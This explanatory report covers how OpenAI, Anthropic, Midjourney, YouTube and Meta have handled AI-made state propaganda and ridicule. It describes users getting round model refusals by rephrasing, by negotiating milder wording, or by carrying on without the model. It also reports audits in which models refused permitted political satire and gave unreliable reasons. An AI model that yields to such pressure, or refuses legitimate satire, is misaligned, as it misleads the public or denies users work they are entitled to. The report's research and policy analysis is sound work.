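OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a different kind of case from the same month, this one Chinese, in which users had ChatGPT write both social media posts and the replies to them to make one team look like many people. One user claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, though OpenAI could not verify this. The group posted dozens of critical comments about *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, then generated a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. The Propaganda Department could have criticized the game under its own name, but signing this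 article would not have made it honest, because the group had written the backlash itself.

The group also wrote comments both for and against the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. No ministry would want to publish both under its own name. The group's worst work targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. Accounts linked to the operation posted a video falsely claiming that she had appeared in a pornographic film, and the users generated hundreds of comments to make it look popular. If a Chinese embassy had posted the video, the accusation would have been just as false and probably more frightening, and OpenAI's rules against deceit, harassment and defamation would still have justified a ban.

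OpenAI's clearest example of a refused state plan comes from October 2025. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. The user wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, after she criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included:

- negative comments about Takaichi, and accusations that she leaned to the far right
- complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
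- fake social media accounts complaining about the cost of living
- posts stirring up anger about American tariffs
- positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on a plan for a messaging campaign against Takaichi that included complaints from invented residents. China's foreign ministry could have published most of the messages under its own name, but not those complaints. OpenAI did not say which part of the plan caused the refusal, so the case doesn't show whether ChatGPT would help a ministry write an openly attributed attack on her.

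The refusal did not stop the operation either. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report to polish, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found matching posts online. One meme showed Takaichi pasted into a photograph with the representative of a nationalist group and claimed that the two had met secretly. That claim would be misleading even if its source were disclosed. On the art site Pixiv, an account using the campaign's hashtag posted five cartoons and listed four of them as AI-generated, but did not say who had ordered them.

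The user's other status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The tactics included a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive, which would be cruel and false even if they appeared on an official website.

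### Has a company banned an openly identified state outlet?

Anthropic has come closest to banning or refusing openly attributed government propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists "state propaganda institutions" among the actors the company caught and describes nine influence operations. It defines such operations by an intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically while concealing" where the activity comes from. The word "typically" means that an openly attributed operation could also qualify, but only if it was intended to deceive or distort.

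One of the nine cases concerns four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news, polls and social media posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote Spanish copy for Sputnik's Latin American audience. An employee of a state-owned outlet wrote on-screen captions, headlines and voice-over scripts for live television, using material from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry. Anthropic also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

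Sputnik and RT are openly Russian, so some of this work reached the public as overt propaganda. But Anthropic gave other grounds for concern, including that the users had tried to conceal their identities. They also passed Russian claims through chains of outlets, so that several sources seemed to have independently confirmed the same story. The former editor spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, ahead of the September 2025 parliamentary election. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent. In one state-media case, when Claude flagged claims as unverified, the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed.

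The ban on the television employee is the hardest to explain as a response to deception. Anthropic did not connect this person to a fake persona or a particular false story. It may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have relied on the person's concealed identity. If the employee had registered openly as RT staff and written only accurate captions that RT aired under its own logo, Anthropic's stated grounds would have given it little reason for a ban, apart from any rule about which countries or sanctioned bodies may use Claude.

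Anthropic banned people who worked for openly identified state outlets, but it did not describe banning a customer that had honestly identified itself as such an outlet. It also did not say that writing for a state broadcaster was enough to lose access.

The three Iranian accounts in Anthropic's report also belonged to people working in or for official bodies. The first body was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which runs Iran's cultural attachés abroad. The account's user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The second, a provincial Islamic Propaganda Office, rewrote the security services' public reports as the work of personas with no apparent link to the services. The third, the Bina Cultural Observatory, attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND.

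The Iranian users also had Claude produce official ministry planning documents with the cultural organisation's branding, including plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic did not say that a branded funeral plan would break its rules by itself. It based the bans on a much larger body of work, most of which made the state's messages appear to come from somebody else.

Some of this work has no openly attributed equivalent. Anthropic linked one user to officials of the United Arab Emirates. This user wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. An Emirati diplomat could have made the same arguments to the council, but they would not have seemed to come from independent Sudanese witnesses.

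A Russian-speaking user ran a daily news operation through Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic, and made the output look like the work of local journalists. Russia could more easily have been open about this operation, because the station could have announced its Russian backing, as RT does. But the same user also forged documents from the country's defence ministry and police. Claude refused when the user asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

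In a Malaysian case, part of the deception concerned a real politician's popularity rather than his identity. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a platform that managed about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, but did not say that he or his staff had asked for them.

### How far the material travelled

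Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which was developed at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and runs from Category One to Category Six, the highest. Category One material stayed on a single platform and found no wider audience. Category Two material appeared on more than one platform with little sign of a real audience, and Category Three material appeared on several platforms and spread to some genuine communities. In Category Four, mainstream media picked the material up.

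| Operation | Apparent speaker | Reach the company observed | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sneer Review" | Unconnected social media users | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos, some perhaps fake | Low Three, if genuine |
| "High Five" | Ordinary Filipinos | Single-digit likes, replies or shares at most | Two |
| Rybar | Rybar, plus unconnected accounts | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | Top of Three |
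| Campaign against Takaichi | Unconnected accounts | At most four views per YouTube video and 108 for a Pixiv meme | OpenAI saw little impact |
| American tariffs and data centres | Ordinary X users, some posing as Americans | Little or no engagement | One |
| Burke Institute | A think tank, plus ordinary users | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
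| Russian state media staff | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, plus other channels | From about 2,000 views for one post to words read on air | None given |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Independent voices and official ones | Channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Radio Lengo Songo | A local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets | Four |
| Emirati operation | Independent activists and witnesses | About 300 fake accounts across several platforms | Three |

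The two operations in OpenAI's October 2026 report scored four and five. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) described them as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had already put two operations at the low end of Category Four in February. In one of these, 53 online articles, some on African news sites, carried the name of a supposed academic called Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

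The AI text doesn't seem to have determined audience size. Rybar's most-viewed and least-viewed tweets came from the same prompt, but an account with more than 600,000 followers posted the most-viewed one, and an account with 827 posted the least-viewed. Anthropic similarly found that the widest genuine reach came when state media broadcast the material on radio or television.

This complicates the case for a policy that targets hidden sources. A thousand fake accounts may reach almost nobody, while a state broadcaster already has viewers and can give them AI-written scripts under its own logo. Audience size alone is therefore a poor reason to treat covert operations as more serious. The objection to them has to rest more on the deception, or on the harm they do to people such as Baloch.

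### How the companies test refusals

The refusals in these investigations were given to real users with large projects, so it is hard to know what difference one sentence would have made. Companies also run controlled tests. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its 600 election prompts. Opus responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 99.8 percent of the time.

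A harder test simulated conversations in which the user pursued an influence operation step by step. Sonnet responded appropriately in 90 percent of cases and Opus in 94 percent. A conversation gives the user more chances to rephrase a request, and Anthropic's investigators have seen users do this in real cases. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's dossiers as political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building.

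Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a campaign without a person prompting each step. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards off, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. These results are from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

For the influence tests, Anthropic defined an operation as coordinated manipulation through "fake personas, fabricated content, or deceptive amplification". Norland's signed cartoon involves none of these. A model could score 100 percent on such a test whether it always refused the embassy or always helped it. The election prompts are a little closer to the embassy's case, since some are requests for campaign content, but Anthropic did not mention any requests from a foreign government.

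### What outside audits have found

Outside researchers have tested political ridicule more directly. The largest recent audit is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for protest flyers criticising leaders and governments in ten places, and for limericks mocking them. Five of these places, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising authority. The other five, including Japan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

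The models refused 14 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a limerick without real criticism as a refusal, so a friendly poem about the Saudi crown prince would count as one. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles but declined to write one criticising the leaders of China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

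The models often gave poor explanations for refusing. Some cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Trump or Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited "lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch, although the request came through an Australian internet address. The Oversight Board warned that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of why it refused, and the Board could not determine what caused the pattern.

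A similar pattern might affect governments. If Sudmark jailed people for mocking its president and Norland tolerated satire, Norland's embassy might have more trouble getting a cartoon mocking Sudmark's president than Sudmark's embassy would have getting one mocking Norland's prime minister. The audit cannot confirm this because the Board wrote its prompts to resemble an average user's, asked only for text and never told the model that a ministry was asking. It also switched off the extra content filters on the cloud services it used, so people using an ordinary chatbot may see different results.

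Other audits have covered more topics. SpeechMap, a public database from 2025, has nearly 500 prompt themes, ranging from satire and civil protest to criticism of religion. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reported that models agreed to argue for outlawing Judaism 10.5 percent of the time and Hinduism 16.1 percent. Those figures show that the target of a request can affect the answer, but they are old by AI standards.

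The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank's project, compared eight developers' usage policies and their models' responses to prompts. Its main subjects included elections and political speech. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. They argue that refusals reflect company policies that are opaque and change often. Repeated testing can therefore reveal changes that a company has not announced.

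These audits mostly vary the topic or the target of a request. None of their published descriptions mentions a government that asks for propaganda and promises to sign it. A researcher could easily test this directly by posing as a private citizen, then as Norland's embassy posting to its official account, and finally as the embassy posting to a fake Sudmark page, and requesting the same cartoon of Sudmark's president each time. If the model fulfilled the first request and refused the second, the refusal would depend on who was asking, because neither request involves deception.

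### Why threat reports cannot show what companies allow

Threat reports describe banned users whom a company chose to write about. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel examples it has found, rather than typical misuse. In its reports, neither company says how many government users it investigated and cleared, or how many signed government posts its models helped write. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how often either company acts against overt propaganda.

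Investigators' methods also tend to turn up covert cases. An outside group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company tipped Anthropic off about Radio Lengo Songo, and a tip from Meta led OpenAI to the Godsin articles. Other clues included the use of VPNs, which hide where a user is, and instructions to make text sound less Russian. An embassy that uses ChatGPT openly and posts the result on its own website is much less likely to be noticed in these ways.

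Investigators also see only part of an operation. Anthropic says that once the material is published, it can no longer observe the operation directly and relies on public evidence and other companies. It may therefore never learn that a ministry put its name on a cartoon.

If foreign ministries tried to use ChatGPT to mock their rivals on official accounts, their absence from OpenAI's reports could mean that OpenAI allowed it, that OpenAI didn't notice, or that the model refused so often that the ministries switched to other tools.

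## What has happened when governments posted AI-made ridicule under their own names?

Governments that publish AI-made ridicule under their own names have mostly been able to keep it online. The best-documented removal came in April 2026, when YouTube took down the channel of an Iranian studio that denied any link to the state. The table lists the main cases. A company may have acted privately even where the entry is "none reported".

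| Who posted what | Source disclosed? | AI use disclosed? | Misleading? | Tool | What companies did | Official defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: altered arrest photograph, January 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Unconfirmed; one test pointed to Google | Google did not explain conflicting tests; no removal by X reported | It was a "meme" |
| White House: Iran war videos, March 2026 | Yes | Unclear | The jokes were obvious | Unknown; perhaps little or no AI | None reported | None reported |
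| US Department of Homeland Security: immigration posts | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the post | Licences for Google and Adobe tools, but no post traced to them | Neither company answered reporters at first | None reported |
| President Trump: cartoon of attacks on reporters, November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Only a false claim about Michelle Obama | Unknown | None reported | He had been joking about a job appointment |
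| California governor's press office: parodies of Trump, from August 2025 | Yes | Usually obvious | No | Unknown | None reported | It was copying the president |
| Iranian embassies: memes and videos, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Jokes, no; a dramatised bombing, possibly | Unknown | None reported | None reported |
| Explosive Media: Lego-style videos, from March 2026 | Brand, yes; state ties, no | The makers told reporters | Possibly, about its backing | Unknown | YouTube and Instagram removed accounts; the YouTube channel later returned | Iran's foreign ministry called it independent |
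| CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster: song about tariffs, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, in the title | No | Unknown | None reported | None reported |

### The White House's altered photograph

On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph on X of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted an altered version that showed tears running down her face. According to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, the caption called her "a far-left agitator", and Vice President JD Vance reposted the picture.

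The altered picture was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of editing, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Image searches reported in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) found no earlier copy online, so the White House does not seem to have gotten it from someone else.

This case closely resembles Norland's lifelike video of Sudmark's president weeping. Everyone could see that the White House had posted the picture, but they couldn't tell from that whether Levy Armstrong had cried. Her lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had been calm. Many X users suspected manipulation, and Noem's version was available for comparison, but anyone who saw only the White House post had little reason to look for another version.

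The White House defended the picture as a joke. Its press office referred reporters to a post by a spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, who wrote, "The memes will continue." David Rand, a Cornell professor quoted in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), said that calling the image a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as humour. The defence is weak because the picture contains no visible joke and humiliates Levy Armstrong only if viewers believe she sobbed. The image of the president as a clockwork general, by contrast, is just as funny to viewers who know it is invented.

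Levy Armstrong was also a private citizen, and the government that posted the picture was prosecuting her. Her lawyer told CBS News that the picture could prejudice potential jurors. Two defence lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much it mattered legally. Jeffrey Lichtman said some people might read her apparent fear as guilt, and that he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby expected no meaningful penalty from a judge and thought the federal charges were the real outrage. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the day after the White House post.

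Nobody has publicly established which tool made the tears. The Intercept ran the picture through SynthID, a Google system that detects hidden markers its AI tools leave. The first test indicated that someone had used Google's AI to alter it, but a later test classified it as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy and did not answer repeated questions about it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that AI editing was likely but that the method was unclear.

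If the White House had used ChatGPT or Claude, OpenAI would have had a reason to act under its rule on realistic likenesses, or Anthropic under its rule on misleading information, whether or not the account was official.

### War clips and deportation videos

The White House's videos of the war with Iran are weaker evidence about AI than news coverage sometimes suggests. *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls them AI-generated, but the two it describes in detail consist largely of borrowed clips. One, posted on 6 March with the caption "justice the American way", combined scenes from superhero films, *Top Gun* and *Braveheart* with footage of strikes on Iran, and ended with the words "flawless victory" from the video game *Mortal Kombat*. The other cut from a strike on Iranian targets to the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants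 asking whether viewers wanted to see him do it again.

An editor could have made both videos without AI. Critics objected mainly that the videos treated killing as entertainment. Karee White, a US Army veteran, told the American broadcaster PBS that she didn't like to see war reduced to "some sort of a gaming strategy type of event". The White House's name on the clips did not address that objection, and an AI label would not have either.

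Better evidence exists about the tools used at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US immigration enforcement. GovTech's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, first published by MIT Technology Review, describes an inventory of the department's commercial AI tools. Under a heading about editing public affairs material, the inventory lists Adobe Firefly and Google's video generator, Veo 3. It also shows that the department uses Flow, a Google film-making tool built around Veo 3. The department estimated that it had 100 to 1,000 licences for the generators.

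The department's agencies had been filling social media with posts about President Trump's deportation campaign. Some showed the faces of people the agencies had arrested, others advertised jobs for agents, and one celebrated "Christmas after mass deportations". Several videos looked AI-generated, but no one could confirm whether AI had made any particular post, or which company's tool had been used. Adobe can add a marker showing that AI made a video, but uploading the video elsewhere can remove it.

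The inventory does show that Google and Adobe were supplying generators to a government department for public communication. At the time, more than 140 current and former Google employees and more than 30 from Adobe were pressing the companies to take a stand against Immigration and Customs Enforcement. They were protesting the agency's conduct and the shooting of a man named Alex Pretti, rather than any deception in the department's videos. A usage policy concerned only with deception would not address their objections.

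### Cartoons the president shared

President Trump's own account raises a different problem because he sometimes shares material other people made. In November 2026 he posted an animated video on Truth Social, which his media company owns. According to *Trump shares animated AI video saying “Michelle Obama is a man”* (Gibbs, 2026), an X user called @DrClownPhD had created it. The video showed Dana White, who runs the mixed martial arts company UFC, as White House press secretary. When reporters asked hostile questions, cartoon fighters pinned them down or carried them off. Trump had suggested White for the job that weekend and later said he was joking.

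A company rule against fulfilling government requests for ridicule would not have stopped this video, because the model would have received its instructions from a private individual. The president became involved only when he reposted the result. The video's attacks on reporters are plainly fictional, but one of the fighters also falsely claims that Michelle Obama is a man, repeating something the real fighter had said that summer. A cartoon can therefore mislead through what its characters say even if nobody mistakes it for footage.

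Trump has withdrawn at least one AI image under pressure from his own supporters. Al Yafai describes a picture, posted on 13 April 2026, of Trump in a white robe healing a man in the manner of Jesus. Conservatives called it blasphemous, and he took it down. Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. He had kept more support for an earlier video in which he flew a fighter jet and dumped excrement on protesters, although it was far ruder about other people.

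### Iran's embassies

Norland's embassy has real counterparts. Business Today (2026) reported that during the 2026 war, Iranian embassies in countries including Zimbabwe, Tajikistan and Indonesia mocked Trump from verified accounts. The embassy in South Africa was especially active. NDTV reported that it posted a musical video in which Trump pleads for ships to pass through a blockade and sings "If you block me then I block you". The caption called it the day's popular music. Another of the embassy's posts showed a damaged American jet hobbling on crutches.

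These jokes would be hard to ban under a deception rule because the embassy identified itself and few viewers would think Trump had released a song about a naval blockade. The caption arguably also meets Anthropic's condition that parody be disclosed, but the humiliation clause, read literally, would still cover the song.

Many of the embassies' best-known jokes needed no AI. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, one account replied "We've lost the keys", according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Some posts were friendly. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* reports that after Trump quarrelled with Italy's government, Iran's embassy in Thailand announced that it loved Italian people, soccer and food.

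The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that posts from Iranian embassies and other official accounts drew about 900 million views in the first 50 days of the war, according to Global Times. Their likes rose thirtyfold compared with the previous 50 days.

Two kinds of embassy post are harder to defend than the song. After the bombing of an Iranian school, the embassy in South Africa posted an AI-generated video of the children and the pilots, which was a dramatisation rather than ridicule. *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (Alpert, 2026) attributes the bombing to US forces. The attack was real, but a viewer could mistake the video's invented scenes for a record of it. An AI label could correct that impression, but the embassy's name would not.

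The second kind is bigotry. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that at least four Iranian embassies posted antisemitic material under their own names after the ceasefire of 8 April. It objected to satanic imagery, conspiracy theories about "Jewish control", and an image comparing Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to Hitler. An AI company could use rules on hatred or conspiratorial narratives to refuse to make the conspiracy material, regardless of who would publish it.

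### Who made the Lego videos?

The most famous ridicule of the war came from Explosive Media, a Tehran group that makes AI animations with Lego-style figures. Al Yafai describes one in which a Lego Trump gambles in a casino, sinks into a pile of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and ends up with a gravestone dated 2026. A spokesperson said the team could produce a two-minute clip in about 24 hours using AI and digital editing, according to NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*. The group has not named its AI tools in published accounts of its work.

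RRM Canada, the Canadian government's unit for monitoring foreign interference, reports in *Explosive Media* that the group began in June 2025 with short videos in Farsi, presented by human hosts, that few people watched. On 7 March 2026 it switched to Lego-style videos in English. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users saw one that month, and that the total was probably 200 million. Russian and Iranian state media helped promote the first video, but only about 4 million of the views came from accounts in those two countries.

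The report's summary says that RRM Canada "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, but its detailed assessment finds only that the group is "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's top security council. The main evidence concerns a man who presented more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos. He strongly resembles a member of the social media team for Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign. The group's Instagram account later credited that team member as a collaborator, and in June 2025 Jalili's Telegram account told followers to find the same person at Explosive Media.

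This is good evidence of a personal and political connection, but not that the state paid for the videos or approved their scripts. The group's own statements are a little more useful. Its representative, who calls himself Mr Explosive, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that the team had fewer than ten members. He first denied working for the state, then acknowledged that the Iranian government was a "customer". The group still claimed editorial independence, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. RTÉ added that the authorities would have shut the group down if they had not supported it.

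In an interview with CGTN, China's English-language state broadcaster, at the end of November 2026, the group's representative again said the government did not run it. He said the group earned money by selling and licensing music, and claimed that a member of the US military gave it part of his monthly pay, according to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026). In Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026), published on 2 December, Iran's state broadcaster celebrated the group's inclusion in a list of influential Muslims.

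The videos are therefore only partly attributed. Viewers know that Explosive Media made them and can easily see that it supports Iran, but they can't tell which ones, if any, the government ordered. In older terms, the videos are closer to grey propaganda than white. Some audiences have assumed a closer connection to the government than anyone has proved. The British channel GB News, for example, shared one on TikTok with text attributing it to Iranian state television.

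Iranian officials sometimes removed doubt about the source of such videos by publishing them themselves. According to ThePrint, an Iranian embassy posted a Lego animation of Iranian forces chasing an American pilot. Disclosing the source would tell viewers who was responsible for that animation but change little else about it.

### What YouTube objected to

YouTube first suspended Explosive Media on 27 March, according to The Jerusalem Post. It terminated the channel in April. The group said YouTube had cited "violent content", and asked whether Lego-style animations were really violent (Combs, 2026, *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*). But a spokesperson said the channel had broken YouTube's policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams (The Star, 2026, *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump*).

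The difference matters because an embassy posting the same videos under its own name would violate a ban on violent animation but might not violate a ban on deceptive practices. But YouTube didn't say what was deceptive. It could have been the group's undisclosed ties, artificial promotion of its videos, or an attempt to return after the first suspension. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether YouTube would have kept the channel up if the Iranian government had openly put its name on it.

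Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the channel independent and said YouTube had shut it down to protect America's "false narrative" about the war from competition, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran slams YouTube ban on pro-Iranian group’s Lego-style AI videos*. Mr Explosive had told the BBC that the government was a customer. If so, Baghaei omitted a connection that viewers might have wanted to know about.

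The termination had little effect, because other creators kept sharing the videos on YouTube. On 11 June, a post on X announced that the channel was back. The group was still calling itself independent in November, so it did not have to admit to a state sponsor to get the channel back.

Some of its videos depict threats to real people, which is a more serious problem than doubtful attribution. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* describes animations depicting threats to Loomer, an American political activist, and other pro-Israel figures. A threat from a group with friends in Iran's security establishment is frightening even in a Lego animation, and it would be more frightening with a ministry's name attached.

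### Official parody in China, California, Ukraine and Taiwan

Chinese state media have used AI for ridicule too. In April 2025 CGTN released a music video about Trump's tariffs, "Look What You Taxed Us Through", under its own name and stated in the full title that the song was AI-generated. Chinese state media also covered other people's ridicule about the Iran war. CGTN interviewed Mr Explosive, while Global Times criticised the White House's clips and praised the Lego videos as "highly imaginative".

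In August 2025 the press office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, began imitating President Trump on its official X account. It copied Trump's capital letters, nicknames and sign-offs, and posted AI-made pictures, including one of Newsom's face on Mount Rushmore. Newsom said he was following Trump's example, and that anyone who disliked his posts should worry about Trump's. The joke works only if viewers recognise the imitation and are not deceived by it.

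Some of the posts also promoted new congressional maps, which California's voters approved in a ballot measure that November. If someone had used ChatGPT to make hundreds of versions of those posts, they could have broken OpenAI's rule against scaled campaign messaging, though most of the Iranian memes would not have.

Older official jokes show that little of this depends on AI. On the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's official Twitter account posted a cartoon of a giant Hitler stroking Vladimir Putin's cheek. Many people outside Russia admired it. In 2020, Taiwan's government used gentler humour to stop a rumour that mask production would cause a toilet paper shortage. It reminded people that they each had only one bottom and published a cartoon of the premier, Su Tseng-chang, wiggling his.

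Taiwan's joke is the easiest to defend because it corrected a falsehood and made fun of the politician who published the joke. Ukraine's is closer to the Norland embassy's, since it humiliates a foreign leader during a conflict. Either drawing would have been no less honest if an AI model had made it instead of an illustrator. A company that refused all official ridicule would have to refuse both drawings.

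### Decisions by Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has come close to the question of AI-made official ridicule but has not decided it. In April 2026 it took up an eight-second video in which Péter Magyar, who had until recently led Hungary's opposition, appeared to rage about robocalls. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) explains that the company found no breach of its misinformation policy and left the video up. The Board dropped the case in May after the person who posted the video deleted it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*.

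The influencer who posted the video in November 2025 was associated with Megafon, a network that promoted Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party. According to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's comment to the Board, EFCSN (2026), Megafon's revenue in 2025 was about $19 million. The origin of the money is unknown, although a Hungarian court had ruled in 2022 that it was reasonable to conclude that some might be public. As with Explosive Media, viewers could identify who posted the video and their politics, but not who, if anyone, had paid for it.

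The network considered the video a borderline fake. Magyar looked realistic, but his gestures were exaggerated and the voice didn't sound like his. It argued that Meta should label such videos even when they are satirical, because a label doesn't spoil the joke. This seems right for most caricature, and labeling the White House's crying picture would have been an easy way to test its claim that the picture was a meme. Other material from the Hungarian campaign needed more than a label. The research institute Political Capital (2026) reports that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's side also used forged documents.

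The Oversight Board chose a label over removal in another case, which concerned an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings in Haifa during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. A user in the Philippines had posted it on a page that claimed to be a news source. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* says Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, and that being misleading is "not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict freedom of expression". This is more permissive than OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on deceptive content, but Meta can label a video already posted on its platform, while a company whose model receives a request has no post to label.

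The Oversight Board has ordered removal for other reasons. In September 2026, it told Meta to take down a deepfake of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). A private user had posted the video, but the same reason would apply if a ministry had posted it.

Meta has removed openly attributed government posts on similar grounds, although AI was not involved. In November 2021 it took down a post in which Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, urged citizens to use any weapon to stop advancing rebels. A spokesman said Meta removes content that breaks its standards from all users, "no matter who they are", according to TechCentral (2021). Meta also removed a post from the other side in the war, by the Tigray regional government's communications office, and the Oversight Board upheld that decision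 because the post threatened violence.

### Midjourney and Xi Jinping

The clearest case of an AI company restricting political satire protected a head of state from ridicule. Midjourney, an American company that makes an image generator, blocked pictures of China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022, and the rule became widely known the next year. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) reported that Xi was then the only world leader whose likeness the company banned. Techdirt noted that users could still make pictures of President Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin.

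David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said he wanted to "minimize drama". He wrote that political satire was unacceptable in China and that allowing it would eventually endanger people there who used the service. Concern for those users is a serious reason, but it doesn't explain why a student in Canada shouldn't draw Xi as Winnie-the-Pooh. The block applied even to users who were honest about the picture's source. It also would have stopped an American official from using Midjourney to mock Xi, while letting a Chinese official with access mock Biden.

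Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Midjourney later applied a similar rule in the United States, blocking images of both expected candidates, Biden and Trump, before the 2024 presidential election. Holz said he didn't really care about political speech and that it was not what Midjourney was for.

### Have the makers of the tools acted?

No AI company is publicly known to have banned a government, or refused its request, solely because the government wanted to publish ridicule under its own name. Anthropic's bans on people who wrote for openly Russian outlets come closest, but the company also accused those users of hiding their identities. Midjourney's block applied to satire about a state, not satire published by one. YouTube, whose owner Google makes AI models, removed Explosive Media, but it acted as the videos' host, and the group does not openly speak for Iran.

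In most of these cases the public doesn't know which company's model made the material, so it can't know which company had the chance to refuse. Homeland Security is an exception, because its inventory lists Google and Adobe as suppliers. Neither company immediately responded to reporters' questions about it.

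## Do the rules treat all governments alike?

No, OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether a government can be a customer, and on what terms, before considering whether it is deceiving anyone. Some governments can't get an account, most get the standard usage policy, and a few can negotiate their own. Two embassies could therefore ask for the same signed cartoon and get different answers for reasons unrelated to propaganda.

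### Governments that can't become customers

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports access to its API, which lets developers build on its models. As of June 2026, the list left out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba. OpenAI gives no reasons for the omissions, but it warns that it may block or suspend accounts that connect from unsupported places. It planned to tighten enforcement from July 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*.

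The list of supported countries restricts access by users' location, not by their employer. Suppose Sudmark is on the list and Norland isn't. A civil servant in Norland's capital can't request the clockwork general, but the list alone doesn't prevent Norland's embassy in Sudmark from doing so. It does exclude a dissident in Norland who wants to mock the government there.

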